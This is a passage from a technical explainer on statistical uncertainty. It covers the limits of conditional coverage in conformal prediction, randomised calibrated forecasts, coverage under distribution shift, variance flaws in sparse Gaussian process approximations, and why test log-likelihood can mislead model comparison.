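To see why, suppose a method learns from 1,000 cases, and only 1 case in 100,000 falls in some narrow range of inputs. There is a 99% chance that the training data contain no case from that range, so the method usually has no data showing whether temperatures there are ordinary or spread evenly over a million degrees. To guarantee 95% coverage if they are spread out, its intervals there must average at least 950,000 degrees. Because the training data look the same either way 99% of the time, the intervals must average at least 940,000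 degrees even if the temperatures are ordinary. The same argument works for any larger spread, so no finite length is enough to guarantee 95% coverage.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. One crude solution is to give every case a 99.5% interval. Even if all the misses (0.5% of cases) fell in a single group containing a tenth of the cases, that group would still have 95% coverage. They proved that, when the inputs are continuous, no method with this guarantee can give shorter prediction sets on average than the best version of this crude solution, or of a variant that sometimes returns an empty set.

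The extra width depends on the tails of the noise distribution. For Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 2.3 times as wide. If the guarantee has to cover every group that makes up a hundredth of the cases, the Gaussian intervals must be 78% wider than the 95% intervals.

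These results concern arbitrary groups. If the analyst fixes the groups in advance, conformal prediction within each group guarantees coverage for that group, provided it has at least 19 held-out cases for a 95% interval. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into small cubes and apply conformal prediction within each. Under smoothness conditions, coverage at every input approaches the nominal level as the data grow and the cubes shrink. This becomes impractical with many inputs. Halving the range of each of the robot arm's 21 inputs already gives about 2.1 million cells, far more than the 44,484 training cases.

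Barber and colleagues also consider overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. A version of split conformal prediction gives useful intervals for such groups when their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest group to be protected. This dimension is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way, and it is d + 1 for balls in a space with d inputs. The method widens the interval for each new case to suit the worst group that the case belongs to.

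### Recent work on approximate guarantees

Research since 2025 has mostly weakened the guarantee or added assumptions. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the input and limit its $L^k$ norm, which is the root mean square when $k = 2$. The two towns' miss rates of 8% and 2% have a mean of 5% but a root mean square of 5.8%, so the model would fail a 5% limit on the root mean square. Higher values of $k$ give more weight to the inputs with the highest miss rates. Lee and Ren's method meets such a limit exactly, with finite data and for any distribution, but it applies the limit to miss rates averaged over neighbouring inputs, not to the rate at each input.

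By contrast, *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a lower bound on coverage at one chosen input, such as a particular patient's age and test results. The bound requires the distribution of outcomes to vary smoothly near that input. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) groups existing methods by approach. Some first model the quantiles or the whole distribution of the target and then apply a conformal correction, while others adapt the correction itself, for example by giving more weight to held-out cases near the new input. According to the paper, the theory remains underdeveloped for data with complex structure, such as networks.

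### Randomised forecasts

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, start from the related result that no test on finite data can establish that an ordinary forecaster is calibrated at every input. If such a forecaster sometimes passes a test, there is another data distribution under which it is badly calibrated but passes that test at least as often.

One proposal is to let the forecaster use random numbers. For each case, it draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, then tries to state a distribution whose r quantile is the outcome. If it succeeds, the PIT value equals r, so it is uniform for every input because of the random draws rather than variation in the outcomes. Since r is known, an analyst can check whether the PIT value matches it with only one outcome per input.

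A forecaster can easily get this kind of calibration without any skill. For each forecast, they could draw r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then state a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1,000 °C and a mean chosen so that 0 °C is the r quantile. With r = 0.9, the mean is −1,282 °C, and a noon temperature of 20 °C has a PIT value of 0.904. For every town and every day, the 95% interval has about a 95% chance of containing the temperature. Returning the whole number line 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise works the same way.

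Zhao and colleagues therefore combine their calibration penalty with log loss. On data about crime rates in US communities, giving the penalty more weight usually improved calibration within the worst-calibrated groups, including groups not specified in advance. It also raised the log loss and the predicted standard deviations. Recalibrating with isotonic regression improved average calibration but did little for the worst groups.

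The method works best when the inputs almost determine the target and the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the outcomes are noisy, the stated distributions must be much wider than the noise to keep every PIT value close to r. The calibration is also lost if a user averages several forecasts for the same input. The method is only a partial answer to the impossibility results, because training may fail to produce the calibration, and a patient still can't tell from it whether the interval they received is right for them.

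### When the cases change

Average coverage holds only for the mix of cases in the test set. If 90% of future forecasts are for the inland town, the two-town model's coverage falls from 95% to 92.6%, although neither the model nor the weather has changed.

Users can also change the mix deliberately. Zhao and colleagues simulated a bank that approves loans using forecasts of customers' creditworthiness. With average calibration, at most 25% of approvals go to unqualified customers if applicants resemble the population used for calibration. This limit no longer holds if unqualified customers learn that the bank overrates them and apply more often. In the simulation, the bank earned less with forecasts trained for individual calibration when customers applied at random, but more when customers exploited its mistakes.

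A test set may also contain almost no cases of the kind that matters. The subset-of-regressors approximation to a Gaussian process, which scored well on the robot arm, has a variance for the underlying function of

σₙ² × k(x)ᵀ M k(x),

where σₙ² is the noise variance, k(x) lists the kernel's values between the input x and the m chosen points, and M is a matrix that does not depend on x. The formula shows the source of the flaw that Williams warns of: where k(x) fades to zero, so does the variance. The projected process approximation adds

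k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

where K holds the kernel's values between the chosen points. Far away this approaches k(x, x), the full uncertainty that the model had about the function before seeing any data.

Suppose the model's prior uncertainty about the function has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The usual bell-shaped kernel falls to 0.0003 at four length-scales from the nearest chosen point, so subset of regressors gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 there, from the noise alone. If the function varies as much as the model first assumed, the correct standard deviation is about 1.0. The 95% interval then contains about 15% of outcomes, and the log loss is 48 nats too high.

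| Share of test cases this far away | Increase in NLPD and MSLL | QCE at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The table assumes that the other forecasts are correct. Log loss clearly reveals the fault in the first row, but all three measures look excellent in the second. A test set of 1,000 cases would have a 90% chance of containing no distant case. If someone uses the model in a new region where every input is distant, nearly every interval will be wrong. An analyst can look for this fault without any outcomes by giving the model inputs far from its training data and checking that the stated uncertainty grows.

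### What log loss leaves open about a model

Researchers also use log loss to support conclusions about things it doesn't measure. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) examines two common assumptions about test log-likelihood, which is NLPD with the sign reversed. One is that a better score means a better approximation to the posterior, the distribution over a model's parameters given the data. The other is that it also means better predictions by other measures, such as root mean squared error.

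For the first assumption, they drew 100 points from a straight line with a slope of 1 and noise that grew with the input. They fitted a model that assumed constant noise with a variance of 1, which was too small. They then compared the exact posterior with approximations designed to overstate the uncertainty about the line's parameters. The extra uncertainty widened the forecasts, which compensated for the missing noise. The widest approximation had the best log loss on 10,000 test points, but its 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.29 to 1.99, while the exact posterior's ran from 0.63 to 1.07. A researcher who chose by log loss would not have concluded that the input affects the target.

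The same thing happened without deliberate widening. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve, using SWAG, a standard method that approximates the posterior from the path of an optimiser. The SWAG learning rate with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst of the five approximations they tried. That approximation's interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, compared with −1.96 to −1.79 for the exact posterior.

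Scores can mislead even when the model is correct, if data are scarce. With ten training points, some approximations scored better than the exact posterior. The exact posterior is the right conclusion from those ten points, but its forecasts may still be some way from the true distribution, and a wider approximation can happen to be closer. With enough data and a correct model, this discrepancy should disappear.

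For the second assumption, Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to a noisy sine curve. The first followed the curve well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, when the true value was 0.1. The second predicted a nearly constant mean, with an error of 0.737, but it had a suitable variance and the better log loss. The NLPDs should be roughly 1.2 for the first model and 1.1 for the second, by the Gaussian formula. Rescaling the first model's standard deviations would lower its NLPD to about 0.4, so the ranking here reflects an easily corrected fault.

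A simple rescaling would not reverse the ranking in the other example. The true relationship was a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the correct line but Gaussian noise, and the other had the correct noise but a line forced to start 0.45 too high.

| Model | NLPD | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct line, Gaussian noise | 1.420 | 1.000 |
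| Wrong line, Laplace noise | 1.389 | 1.025 |

With 100,000 training points and 395,000 test points, chance can't explain either difference. The first model is the better choice for someone who needs only a point forecast, and the second for someone who needs densities.

With enough independent test cases from the distribution of interest, a user may conclude that the model with the lower NLPD predicts distributions closer to the true one on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But its parameters, and even its predicted means and variances, may not be more accurate. Deshpande and colleagues cite a proof that two distributions can have a small divergence while their means and variances are arbitrarily far apart.

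For example, a model could match the correct temperature forecast, with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, except that it places 0.1% of its probability near a million degrees. Its NLPD and MSLL would be only 0.001 nats higher than the correct forecast's, and its QCE at the 95% level would be 0.001. But the mean of its forecast would be 1,020 °C, so an expected heating bill calculated from it would be meaningless. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits the quantity of interest, such as squared error for means or the Dawid–Sebastiani score for means and variances. Both scores would be much worse for this forecast than for the correct one.
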